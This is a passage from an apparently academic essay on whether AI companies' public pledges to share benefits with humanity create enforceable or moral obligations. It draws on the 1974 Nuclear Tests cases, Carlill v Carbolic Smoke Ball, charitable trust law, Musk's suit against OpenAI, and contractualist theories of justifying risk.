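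Larkfield's directors could reply that the laboratory *is* a way of sharing. Liberman's case of Greta, a member of a religious order who has vowed silence, shows why this kind of reply can be tempting. Greta sees a heavy planter about to fall on a monk at prayer and shouts to warn him. Liberman suggests that she may not have broken her vow, because its purpose was discipline and saving someone is not undisciplined. The directors could similarly say that the purpose of their pledge was human welfare. But their interpretation would let them keep control of a trillion dollars, whereas Greta gains nothing from hers.

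If the reassured hearer were a promisee, she could answer that this wasn't what the company had told her. She could also decide whether to accept the laboratory instead of her share. If the pledge is only an oath, she or anyone else can still point out what "share" meant to ordinary readers when Larkfield published the pledge, which rules out the most self-serving interpretations. But where the words are still unclear, no one outside the company has the authority to choose between the remaining interpretations, unless Larkfield agrees to an independent judge or the law provides one.

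## How law treats undertakings addressed to everyone

A court can sometimes settle a disagreement between a company and the public about what a pledge means. Courts have dealt with undertakings addressed to everyone for more than a century, and lawyers have worked out in some detail when they are binding, who can enforce them and how they end.

The law offers tested models of how an undertaking to everyone could give somebody a claim, but it doesn't settle what anyone owes morally. Ana owes Ben the lift she promised him even though no court would make her drive him, and a company that wins a case because its critics sued too late may still have broken its word.

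### France's announcement that it would stop testing

In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France in the International Court of Justice. Australia had repeatedly asked for an assurance that the tests would end, and France had not given one. France took no part in the hearings.

Between June and October 1974, French officials made several public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests. The president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. A diplomatic note to New Zealand added that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference he had made it clear that this round would be the last. The foreign minister told the United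 Nations in September that France had taken steps to test underground from the following year. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he hadn't added "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he had not.

Australia's attorney-general told the Senate in September that a plan to test underground was different from an assurance never to test in the air again, and that France had given Australia nothing that protected it in law.

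The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a state's public declaration binds the state if it intends to be bound. Other states don't have to give anything in exchange, accept the declaration or even react to it, and the declaration need not be addressed to any particular state. In the case before the Court, France had told the international community as a whole that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, and had to assume that other states might rely on what it said. The Court based the obligation on good faith, and held that interested states "are entitled to require that the obligation thus created be respected".

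Australia was in much the same position as the disbeliever. It had studied the French statements and denied that they amounted to an undertaking. The Court answered that Australia's opinion wasn't decisive and that it had to judge for itself what France meant. Under Scanlon's Principle F, France would have owed Australia nothing at that point, because Australia didn't expect France to keep to its plan. The Court wrote a great deal about trust and confidence, as Scanlon might, but it didn't require anyone to have trusted France.

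The Court found, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim no longer had any object, since France was now obliged to do what Australia wanted. France was bound only to what it had said it would do. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand went back to the Court, which refused to reopen the case because the 1974 undertaking had covered only atmospheric tests.

The Court referred only to the entitlements of states. A family on an island downwind of the tests could benefit from the undertaking, but only a government could insist that France keep it. The people of French Polynesia, where the tests took place, were in a weaker position than most because they lived under French rule, and the state that would normally represent them was the one that had made the promise.

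### The judges who disagreed

In *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, four of the six dissenters (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974) objected that the Court had rewritten Australia's case. Australia had asked for an order to stop the tests, but its main request was for a declaration that they were unlawful. France had carried out 12 tests in 1973 and 1974, and its promise to stop in 1975 left open whether those tests had violated Australia's rights and whether Australia could later seek compensation. The objection seems right, and it applies to moral complaints too. If someone says that you wronged her by exposing her to a danger, you haven't answered her by promising not to do it again.

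In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro* (1974), the judge doubted that France had made a legally binding promise. He distinguished between policy announcements, promises that bind only morally, and promises that bind in law. He accepted that the French statements were clear, formal and repeated, but saw no sign that France had wanted to take on an obligation as strong as a treaty. He asked, "and vis-à-vis whom, the whole world?" Following Grotius, he also held that, with few exceptions, a promisor may withdraw a promise until the other party accepts it. Even Judge Forster, who voted with the majority, thought that moving the nuclear tests underground was just a technical step forward.

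The legal scholar Alfred Rubin questioned how much support the new rule had. In *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations* (1977), he counted only six of the fifteen judges as agreeing with the paragraphs that state it. Three judges in the majority did not endorse the reasoning, and the joint dissenters took no position because nobody had argued the point before the Court. Some older precedents were also rather different, since they involved negotiations between two states or statements made in court.

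According to Rubin's notes, France argued in the UN Security Council in 1957, after Egypt had issued a declaration about the Suez Canal, that a state could amend or annul a unilateral declaration in the same way it had made it. If France still believed this in 1974, it can hardly have intended to give up the power to change its mind. The Court nevertheless held that the French undertaking did not come with "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

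The Court claimed to look for France's intention, which is what would matter to Owens. But it looked for that intention in what France had said to the world, so in practice its approach was closer to Shiffrin's.

### Clear terms and arbitrary withdrawal

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned the judgment and later practice into ten rules, the *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States*. The rules cover only formal declarations by states, so they don't apply to companies, but they deal with several problems that a pledge to humanity also raises.

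A state may address a declaration to one or more states, to "other entities", to the international community as a whole, or to several of these at once. When the king of Jordan gave up his country's claims to the West Bank in 1988, he was addressing the whole international community, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. The declaration must come from someone with the power to bind the state, such as its head of government or foreign minister. Several statements can together create an obligation that none would have created alone. If we treated companies the same way, we would have to read a developer's charter alongside its later announcements, including those that weaken it.

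A state's declaration can't impose duties on other states unless they clearly accept them. States can also refuse a gift. The Commission mentions, for example, that Uruguay refused a donation of vaccines from Cuba.

A declaration binds only if its terms are clear and specific. If its scope is in doubt, the Commission favours the narrower reading, and it advises particular caution when the declaration has no specific addressee. France's undertaking is easily specific enough, because it is easy to tell whether a bomb has exploded in the atmosphere, but a pledge to "share the benefits of our AI with all of humanity" might well be too vague to bind.

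There is less reason to be so lenient with a company, because the narrow reading protects the freedom of states to govern themselves, and Larkfield has no comparable freedom. Courts often resolve unclear terms in a company's standard customer contract against the company, because it chose the words. Larkfield also chose its words, and nobody else had a chance to change them.

The Commission's rule on withdrawal falls between an ordinary promise and Molina's revocable commitment. A state may end its obligation without anyone's consent, but not arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends, among other things, on any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed. Unlike Paula, a state that withdraws for bad reasons is still bound.

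Anthropic's decision to drop its general commitment to pause gives a mixed result under this test. The company had the right to revise the policy, which counts in its favour, but some people say they based career decisions on the commitment, which counts against it. A fundamental change of circumstances would be hard to show, because Anthropic was preparing for a situation that it said had not yet arisen. There is no equivalent of the International Court to weigh these points for a company's pledge.

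### Rewards offered to the world

Private law has an older way of dealing with promises made to the public. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler three times a day for two weeks. It said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. Louisa Carlill bought the inhaler, used it as directed, caught influenza and claimed the reward. The company replied that the advertisement was mere sales talk and that nobody can make a contract with the whole world.

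In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, the English Court of Appeal decided in Carlill's favour. The company had made an offer to the whole world, but it had a contract only with people who met the condition. Carlill accepted the offer by using the smoke ball, so she didn't have to write to the company first. The company's bank deposit helped to show that it meant the advertisement seriously.

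The condition identifies the promisees. Carlill could prove that she was owed £100, while neighbours who had read the same newspaper and done nothing were owed nothing. Larkfield's declaration has no condition, so nobody can prove a claim in this way. English law also doesn't usually enforce a promise unless the promisee gives something in return, and Larkfield asked for nothing. Like the smoke-ball company's deposit, Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares into a fund makes the pledge look serious. But until Anthropic says who qualifies for the money, nobody can prove that they are owed any of it, as Carlill could.

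Under Germany's civil code, anyone who publicly promises a reward for an act owes it to whoever performs the act, even if that person wasn't acting for the sake of the reward. Nobody has to accept the promise for it to be binding. Suppose Larkfield promises $1,000 to anyone who reports a dangerous fault in its AI. A nurse who has never heard of the reward reports such a fault because she is worried about her patients. Under the German rule, Larkfield owes her the money. She is a legal counterpart of the person who never hears of a pledge to humanity, except that she has done something that identifies her. Larkfield could withdraw the reward before anyone had reported such a fault, but normally only by announcing the withdrawal the same way it announced the reward.

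Scots law enforces some promises that nobody has accepted and that require nothing in return. The seventeenth-century jurist Viscount Stair defended this rule against Grotius. He pointed out that people make promises to those who are absent, to infants and to those not yet born, none of whom can accept. He also thought that a promise is void if the promisee rejects it, but not if the promisee merely fails to accept it. Shiffrin and Reinach's followers defend a similar view in ethics.

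A Scottish court would still have to find that Larkfield meant to bind itself legally, and that its words were definite enough to enforce. A vague promise to share would probably fail. If Larkfield had written "We will pay $100 to every person alive on 1 January who asks us for it", the promise would be much easier to enforce, and someone who disbelieved it would have as good a legal claim as someone it reassured.

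### When the company promises a city

A company may promise to serve the public in a contract with someone else. In the 1920s, a water company had a contract with the city of Rensselaer, New York, to supply water to homes, public buildings and fire hydrants. A fire spread from another building to a warehouse owned by the H. R. Moch Company. Moch sued the water company for the loss, saying that it had known about the fire and failed to supply enough water to put it out.

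New York's highest court dismissed the claim in 1928. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the water company had made its promise to the city. Residents benefited from that promise, but the public benefits from almost any contract a city makes to improve its services. Members of the public could sue on the contract only if it showed that the company had meant to compensate them directly. Cardozo thought the company was unlikely to have meant this, because one fire can destroy many buildings and it would have taken on a crushing burden for a modest fee.

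Moch was therefore in the same position as the elderly mother in Hart's example, with the city as the promisee. The ruling would also make it hard for a member of the public to sue over the White House Accord, even if the Accord were a contract. The companies agreed to audits but did not agree to compensate everyone a badly audited AI system might injure.

Cardozo's worry about the burden is a weaker argument against claims to a share of Larkfield's wealth. A water company's liability could far exceed what it earned from the city, whereas Larkfield pledged only to share what it had, so adding claimants doesn't increase the total it owes. Distributing the money to everyone could be expensive, but that is a reason to set up a simple scheme, not to deny that anybody has a claim.

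### Charities and their protector

An ordinary trust gives its beneficiaries claims they can enforce themselves, but a court has to be able to identify the beneficiaries. In 1986 an English court refused to uphold a trust for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire, partly because their number, about 2.5 million, made it unworkable. A trust for humanity would have more than three thousand times as many beneficiaries.

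A charitable trust avoids this difficulty because it exists for a purpose, such as relieving poverty or supporting medical research. The public benefits, but no member of it has to show that the trustees owe her anything in particular. A public official, usually the attorney general, makes sure that the trustees carry out the purpose. If the purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can change it to a similar one without everyone's consent.

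If the promise is to humanity as a body, Larkfield's promisees have nobody who can make demands on their behalf. The law gives a charity's beneficiaries an official who can, but she doesn't have to act whenever a beneficiary complains, and she may have hundreds of other charities to watch.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, so California's attorney general had a say when it restructured. In October 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding that mentions duties to the non-profit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The memorandum is more useful to the public than the 2018 Charter in one respect, because a second party can hold OpenAI to it.

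The shopkeeper in Kenya is presumably one of these public beneficiaries, but she didn't sign the memorandum. If she thinks OpenAI has breached it, she would most obviously write to the attorney general, who is elected by Californians and for whom she cannot vote. The attorney general also agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Anyone who thought this was a bad bargain for humanity could criticise it but could not refuse it on their own behalf.

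### Who could complain about OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor can enforce a charitable trust. Musk helped found the non-profit and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by in effect becoming a closed, for-profit company. OpenAI replied that a donor has no right to enforce such a trust.

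Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that before 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue as well, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, mainly from the general public.

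Donors are now among those who can sue. In an earlier case that the judge relied on, a foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on certain conditions. When the university failed to appoint a qualified person, the foundation could go to court. Nobody suggested that the right to sue belonged to the patients who might have benefited from the research, though they had much more at stake.

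Musk likewise had standing because he had given money, arguably on the conditions that OpenAI remain a non-profit and share its technology openly. Sending the money through intermediaries didn't change this. But someone who had given nothing would not have had standing merely as a member of humanity.

Musk also alleged fraud. In California, a promise made with no intention of keeping it can count as a false statement of fact, so an insincere pledge may be fraudulent. But the person suing must have reasonably relied on the pledge and lost something as a result. If Larkfield had lied in its declaration, the engineer who worked for half pay might have a case. The disbeliever would not, because she never relied on it, and neither would a reader who was comforted by it but lost nothing.

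The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors decided in two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was only advisory, as DW reported, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, and the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as adding that "OpenAI was founded to benefit all of humanity."

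*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a University of Western Australia commentary on the verdict, concludes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of non-profits. For example, the deadline for suing depended on what Musk knew and when, though the public had not chosen him to represent it and could not control how quickly he acted. A donor may also have interests of his own, and Musk owned a competing AI company.

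### Claims for individuals or a protector for everyone

Larkfield could have used any of several legal forms for its pledge, and they would have put different people in charge of it.

| Legal form | Who could insist on the pledge | Who would be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration like France's | Governments | Individuals, except through a government |
| Reward, under English or German law | Each person who meets the condition | Everyone else |
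| Scots unilateral promise | Each promisee who hasn't rejected it | Anyone whom the words don't clearly cover |
| Contract with a city or state | The city or state | Individuals, unless the contract clearly gives them a claim |
| Charitable trust | The attorney general, trustees, donors and others with a special interest | Ordinary members of the public |

Rewards and Scots promises give individuals claims that they can enforce or waive on their own. Such claims require definite terms and a way to tell who is included. A charitable trust can be much vaguer about its beneficiaries. It can protect infants, unborn people and people who never hear of it on the same terms as everyone else, because beneficiaries don't have to do anything. But they don't control the obligation, so on Hart's theory none of them has a right.

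A company could combine these forms to give people both kinds of protection. Larkfield could put its shares in a charitable trust for the benefit of humanity and also promise a fixed payment to every adult who registers by a certain date. Someone who registered could sue for her payment, and an attorney general could protect the rest of the fund for people who were too young to register or not yet born. Lawyers could draft this today, so a company that publishes only a sentence about benefiting everyone has chosen not to let anybody enforce it. That choice is some evidence that the company didn't mean to give anyone a legal claim. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company has a moral obligation, since people often give their word without wanting to involve the courts.

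## Whether a pledge of benefits can justify the risk to those exposed

A pledge might also be useful to the company that makes it. Suppose Larkfield's AI could make everyone richer but could also do terrible damage, and that the company never asked the public whether to build it. The people who bear this risk without having agreed to it are the exposed public. If one of them objects, Larkfield might reply that it has promised her a share of whatever the AI produces. This reply has three premises:

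1. Larkfield may impose a serious risk on people only if it can justify the risk to each of them.
2. If Larkfield owes a person a share of the benefits, this helps to justify the risk to her.
3. Because of the pledge, Larkfield owes each person a share.

If all three are true, the pledge helps to justify the risk to everyone, but it may not be enough. Larkfield might also have to take precautions, for example.

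The third premise is already doubtful. On most of the theories we have considered, the pledge gives no claim to the person who never hears of it, and the infant has one only later or through a guardian, if at all. Yet a catastrophe could kill them both tomorrow. The refuser would still be in danger after turning down Larkfield's benefits. So even if the first two premises are true, the argument applies to only some of the people at risk.

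The risk may be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts as a group put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24. Under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable.

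### Justifying a risk to each person

The first premise fits the views of contractualists such as Scanlon, who compare one person's burden with another's and don't add up small benefits to many people. They would not allow killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Utilitarians would reject the premise because they do add up benefits. To them, the pledge matters only if it changes what people are likely to receive.

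Contractualists disagree about how to treat a burden that may never occur. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Jeb loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury.

*Ex ante* contractualists, including Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick, consider each person's prospects before anyone gets hurt. A one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm is a smaller burden than giving up air travel, so someone facing that chance could not reasonably reject a principle that permits flying. *Ex post* contractualists consider the people who will be injured, an expected ten or so. Losing an arm is a much heavier burden than losing a holiday, so these people could reject the principle unless they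 receive enough compensation.

Aaron James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma between the ex post view, which makes most public policy hard to justify, and the ex ante view, which may be hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen proposes a middle view that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

The ex ante view is less helpful to Larkfield than to an airline, because a 5% chance of dying is still a heavy burden on each person after we discount it. The ex post view is usually stricter, but here it is oddly lenient. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and allows that an ex post contractualist might discount less likely harms. If an AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise kills nobody, the harm is far from certain, so an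 ex post contractualist might discount it. But it would be absurd to be stricter with an airline that will injure ten farmers than with a company that might kill all of us. Ex post contractualists should probably drop the requirement of near certainty for harms that would affect everyone at once.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can be a burden even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. Unlike Jeb, who could at least have moved to another farm, people cannot move away from a worldwide catastrophe.

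### Consent and the right to object

Justifying a risk to someone is different from getting her consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the people they expose to risk.

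Häggström doesn't think each person should have a veto, since this would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. But he reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less shouldn't count as informed consent, because individuals couldn't opt out. Häggström himself proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters know about it.

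Under contractualism, an individual can't stop Larkfield just by saying no, but a strong enough objection is decisive no matter how many people are on the other side. The pledge doesn't change this. Someone who reads and believes the declaration has not agreed to anything, let alone to a risk it doesn't mention.

### Giving a benefit and preventing a harm

In a 1999 essay on whether creating a person can wrong her, Shiffrin argued that a benefit doesn't excuse a harm the way preventing a worse harm does. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to pull him out of danger. But suppose a rich man flies over a neighbouring island, whose comfortable inhabitants he has no way of contacting, and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each. He tries not to hit anybody, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall.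 Shiffrin thinks the rich man still wronged him by harming him without his consent merely to give him a benefit.

If she is right, the second premise is false for many people. A cash payment to a retired woman in Norway is like the gold. Larkfield also has less excuse than the rich man, because it could have asked the woman and it expects to make a fortune itself.

A share might do more for a family without medicine or clean water, since it could prevent illness or death. So the kind of benefit matters as well as its size. In an example Endörfer takes from James, we let ambulances break traffic rules, even though they will sometimes hit people, because any of us might need one. Endörfer adds that an ambulance shouldn't run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. Similarly, a treatment for a deadly disease could help justify a risk to life that a cash dividend could not.

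In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI might cure disease and ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. They have about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

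On Bostrom's account, Larkfield would be more like the rescuer than like the man with the gold. But the rescuer couldn't ask for consent because the man in danger was unconscious, while surgeons have to ask patients who are awake. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

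Patients also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. If success adds 20 years, someone with five years left gains from the gamble as long as the risk is below 80%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. A surgeon can operate on only the first patient, but Larkfield would expose both to the risk.

The comparison with surgery also assumes that everyone who takes the risk can get the cure. If only rich people could afford it, poor people would be risking their lives for somebody else's treatment. A pledge to share could matter most here because, if Larkfield keeps it, each person at least has a chance of receiving the benefit that is supposed to justify the risk to her.

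### Whether the public owes anything in return

Larkfield might also argue that people who enjoy its benefits ought to accept some danger in return. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued against such debts. In his example, which the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society* quotes, your neighbours find a public address system and assign each adult a day to play records and tell stories over it. You enjoy listening for 138 days, and then your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take your turn, since you never asked for the entertainment. If he is right, a student who has used Larkfield's free tutoring doesn't owe it to the company to tolerate its dangerous research.

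Klosko replies in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* that the most important benefits the state provides are public goods, which people receive whether or not they accept them, so refusing such a good doesn't have the same implications as refusing something one could do without. This may explain why citizens should help pay for an army that protects them all. Larkfield could say its AI protects everyone from pandemics in much the same way.

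The argument from fairness applies to people who share the work of a common scheme, but Larkfield runs its own scheme and keeps the profits until it decides to share them. It also asks for much more than the day spent running a public address system in Nozick's example. Klosko's reply doesn't cover money or software, which people can easily turn down.

AI developers may owe the public something, rather than the reverse. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that Nozick's objection protects people who benefit passively, whereas AI developers actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to train their systems. Developers also rely on publicly funded schools, laboratories and infrastructure. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that developers owe the public a return, which they should provide by making sure that everyone benefits.

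### A likely share and an owed share

If Larkfield does offer a share of the right kind, how far this helps justify the risk depends partly on how likely people are to receive the share. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Larkfield's project exposes each person to a 1% chance of an injury that would take $100,000 to compensate fully, which by Nozick's definition means leaving her no worse off than if the company had never acted. Her expected loss is therefore $1,000. Larkfield has pledged her $2,000 if the project makes money. The project has an 80% chance of making money, and if it does, there is a 50% chance that Larkfield will pay. The pledge is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $800 to her in expectation, so her expected net loss is $200.

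If the directors take the pledge seriously because they owe her the money, the chance of payment might rise to 75%. The pledge would then be worth $1,200 and she would expect to gain $200. But this improvement comes from the higher chance of payment, and it would be just as large if the directors owed her nothing and paid only because they feared a boycott.

If Larkfield owes her the $2,000, she can also demand it, and complain that she has been wronged if it doesn't arrive. Being able to do so has some value, especially on Owens's view that people want authority for its own sake. But owing the money doesn't make a 50% chance of payment certain, so Larkfield can't count the full $2,000 in its favour. The company could do much more to justify the risk by giving money to an independent trustee before starting the project.

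An equal share also compensates injured people poorly. Anyone the project injures loses $100,000 and is still owed only $2,000. Endörfer makes a similar point about Jeb. Paying $500,000 to each person injured by debris has the same expected value as paying 50 cents to everyone under the flight paths, so someone considering only their prospects before the accident has no reason to prefer the first scheme unless they dislike risk. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already received his 50 cents.

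Endörfer takes this to count against ex ante contractualism. Its defenders can reply that people dislike risk, or that we have a separate duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger advance payment would outweigh a normal dislike of risk, and that a duty to help may require only driving Jeb to the hospital. Whichever theory is right, a pledge to compensate everyone the AI injures would better answer the complaints of the injured than a pledge to give everybody the same amount. Kumar also thinks that a justified principle for air travel would require reasonable care and give injured people a claim to compensation.

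Even full compensation doesn't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and pays for any damage. This is wrong however generous the payment, because it treats the stranger's body as something the shooter may use for a fee. Building a useful technology is not as bad, but a company that exposed people to an avoidable danger and then cited its pledge as justification would be treating them in a similar way.

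### Claims that nobody can collect

The worst risk from AI is death, which no payment can compensate for. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term and added, "Most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

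When an accident kills one person, her family can usually claim compensation. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no family would be left to claim compensation, and neither the courts nor Larkfield would exist to provide it. The pledge is therefore worth most if the project goes well, when people have the least to complain about, and it can't compensate anyone for the catastrophe that is their strongest reason to object.

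Paying in advance would help only a little. Larkfield could give everyone $125 tomorrow, but nobody would think this made up for being killed next year. A fund held by an independent trustee would be more useful after a smaller disaster, because the survivors could claim on it even if Larkfield had gone bankrupt.

Larkfield could reply that a benefit can justify a risk of death without compensating those who die. People accept a small chance of dying whenever they drive to work, though those who die on the road get nothing back. This reply is fair for small risks, particularly when the people who take them also choose and enjoy the benefits, but it is weak when the chance of death is several per cent and the benefit is a modest dividend. An owed share can therefore improve someone's prospects enough to help justify the risk, but it can't replace safety or consent.

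### Claims that come from the risk itself

Larkfield's argument starts with the pledge and uses it to justify the risk, which may be the wrong order. The risk may already give the exposed public a claim to fair treatment, and the pledge may only acknowledge that claim or settle what it includes.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not its makers have pledged anything. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to meet this claim. Besides the argument from public knowledge, they appeal to human rights, to the good that developers can do with relatively little sacrifice, to the unfairness of letting birthplace decide people's prospects, and to injustice in the world economy. They also mention, without developing the idea, that developers may owe compensation to the people they expose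 to risk.

These arguments don't all support directed obligations. The appeal to the good that sharing would do, for instance, may support only an undirected one. The argument from risk more clearly supports a directed obligation, because Larkfield is doing something *to* each person it endangers. If a neighbour stores explosives in his cellar, the family next door has a complaint that people in the next town don't have, even though he promised the family nothing.

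A claim based on risk doesn't depend on uptake either. The infant, the disbeliever and the person who never hears of the pledge all have such a claim if Larkfield endangers them. The refuser has one too, since he wrote to turn down a gift, not to give up his protection. The unborn person will presumably have one when she is born, if Larkfield is still endangering people then.

But while the family next door can demand that the neighbour remove the explosives or store them safely, and that he pay for the damage if they go off, they can't demand a share of the profits from his fireworks business. Philosophers disagree about what he owes them if nothing explodes. On the ex post view, as Endörfer describes it, only people who suffer harm have a claim to compensation. So the risk gives the exposed public a strong claim to precautions and, if they are harmed, to compensation, but a much weaker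 claim to a share of Larkfield's trillion dollars.

### What a promise adds to an existing reason

Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, offer a theory that could connect the pledge with these earlier claims. They think a promise can't create an obligation out of nothing. When Ana promises Ben a lift, she also communicates, usually without saying so, a reason to drive him for his sake, such as that he would otherwise miss his train. Riedener and Schwind call this reason the point of the promise. Promising turns it into a duty by strengthening it and barring Ana from acting on certain competing reasons, such as wanting to finish her book.

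On this theory, the strength of the duty depends on the reason behind it. In one of the theory's examples, someone who promises to look after a friend's horse has a stronger obligation than someone who promises to look after her thyme. If Larkfield had explained that it would share its wealth because its work endangers everyone, its obligation would be stronger than if it had only wanted to give people a pleasant surprise. If it had openly said that sharing would be good publicity, it would have given no reason to share for anyone else's sake, and so would have no promissory obligation at all.

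This alone doesn't establish to whom Larkfield owes anything, since it can have a reason to help someone for his sake without owing him help. Riedener and Schwind also think a promisee plausibly has to accept the promise in some form. So if Larkfield's only earlier reason to share was that people would be better off, its pledge still needs a promisee, and the infant is no closer to having a claim. But if Larkfield already owed each exposed person fair treatment, it had an obligation to each of them before it made the pledge.

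A promise can still add to an existing obligation. Riedener and Schwind describe Alice, who already ought to come to an old friend's farewell drinks because he is emigrating and has invited her. If she also promises to come, she needs a stronger excuse to stay away, and her friend can complain about a broken promise as well as about her neglect. Similarly, if Larkfield already owed people compensation for injuries, a pledge to pay it would make it harder for the company to excuse not paying by saying that its investors objected.

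A pledge could also settle details that the earlier claim left open, such as how much an injured person should receive and by when. But pledging a smaller amount doesn't reduce what is owed. If fair compensation for an injury is $100,000 and Larkfield pledges $2,000, the injured person can take the $2,000 and ask for the rest, unless she has agreed to accept less.

Riedener and Schwind reject Owens's bare wrongings. If Yuri promises Zora to count the blades of grass in his garden, and both know that there is no reason to do it, they think he has no obligation. Their view makes little difference to most of Larkfield's readers, because the readers' wanting the money is enough to give Larkfield a reason to pay. It matters more when circumstances change. A promise no longer binds once its point has disappeared, so if Larkfield pledged yearly payments only because its AI was dangerous, it could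 stop them after shutting the AI down. It would still owe any unpaid amounts for the years when people were in danger.

The theory also counts against the directors' idea of building a laboratory instead of handing out money. A promisor may substitute something else only if it clearly serves the point of the promise at least as well. Someone who has promised to cheer up a friend by meeting him for a drink can't simply post him records instead, since the friend could reasonably prefer the company. Likewise, a poor family could reasonably prefer cash this year to the prospect of a medical discovery, so Larkfield would need their agreement to the exchange.

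### If the company withdraws the pledge

Suppose Larkfield kept the right to revise its pledge and now withdraws it while continuing its dangerous work. If people's claims came only from the pledge, they lose those claims, except to payments already due. If the pledge only strengthened a claim they already had because of the risk, they lose the added strength and the agreed terms but keep the original claim, since it never depended on the pledge.

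The same applies to pledges about safety. If members of the public already had a claim that Anthropic not expose them to unjustified danger, they still have it now that the company has dropped its general commitment to pause. But they can no longer hold the company to a published rule, and would have to argue about which dangers are unjustified.

Withdrawing the pledge could weaken Larkfield's justification for the risk. Some people might have agreed to bear the risk in return for a share of the benefits. If Larkfield cancels that share, it can no longer rely on their agreement and must either stop endangering them or justify the danger another way.
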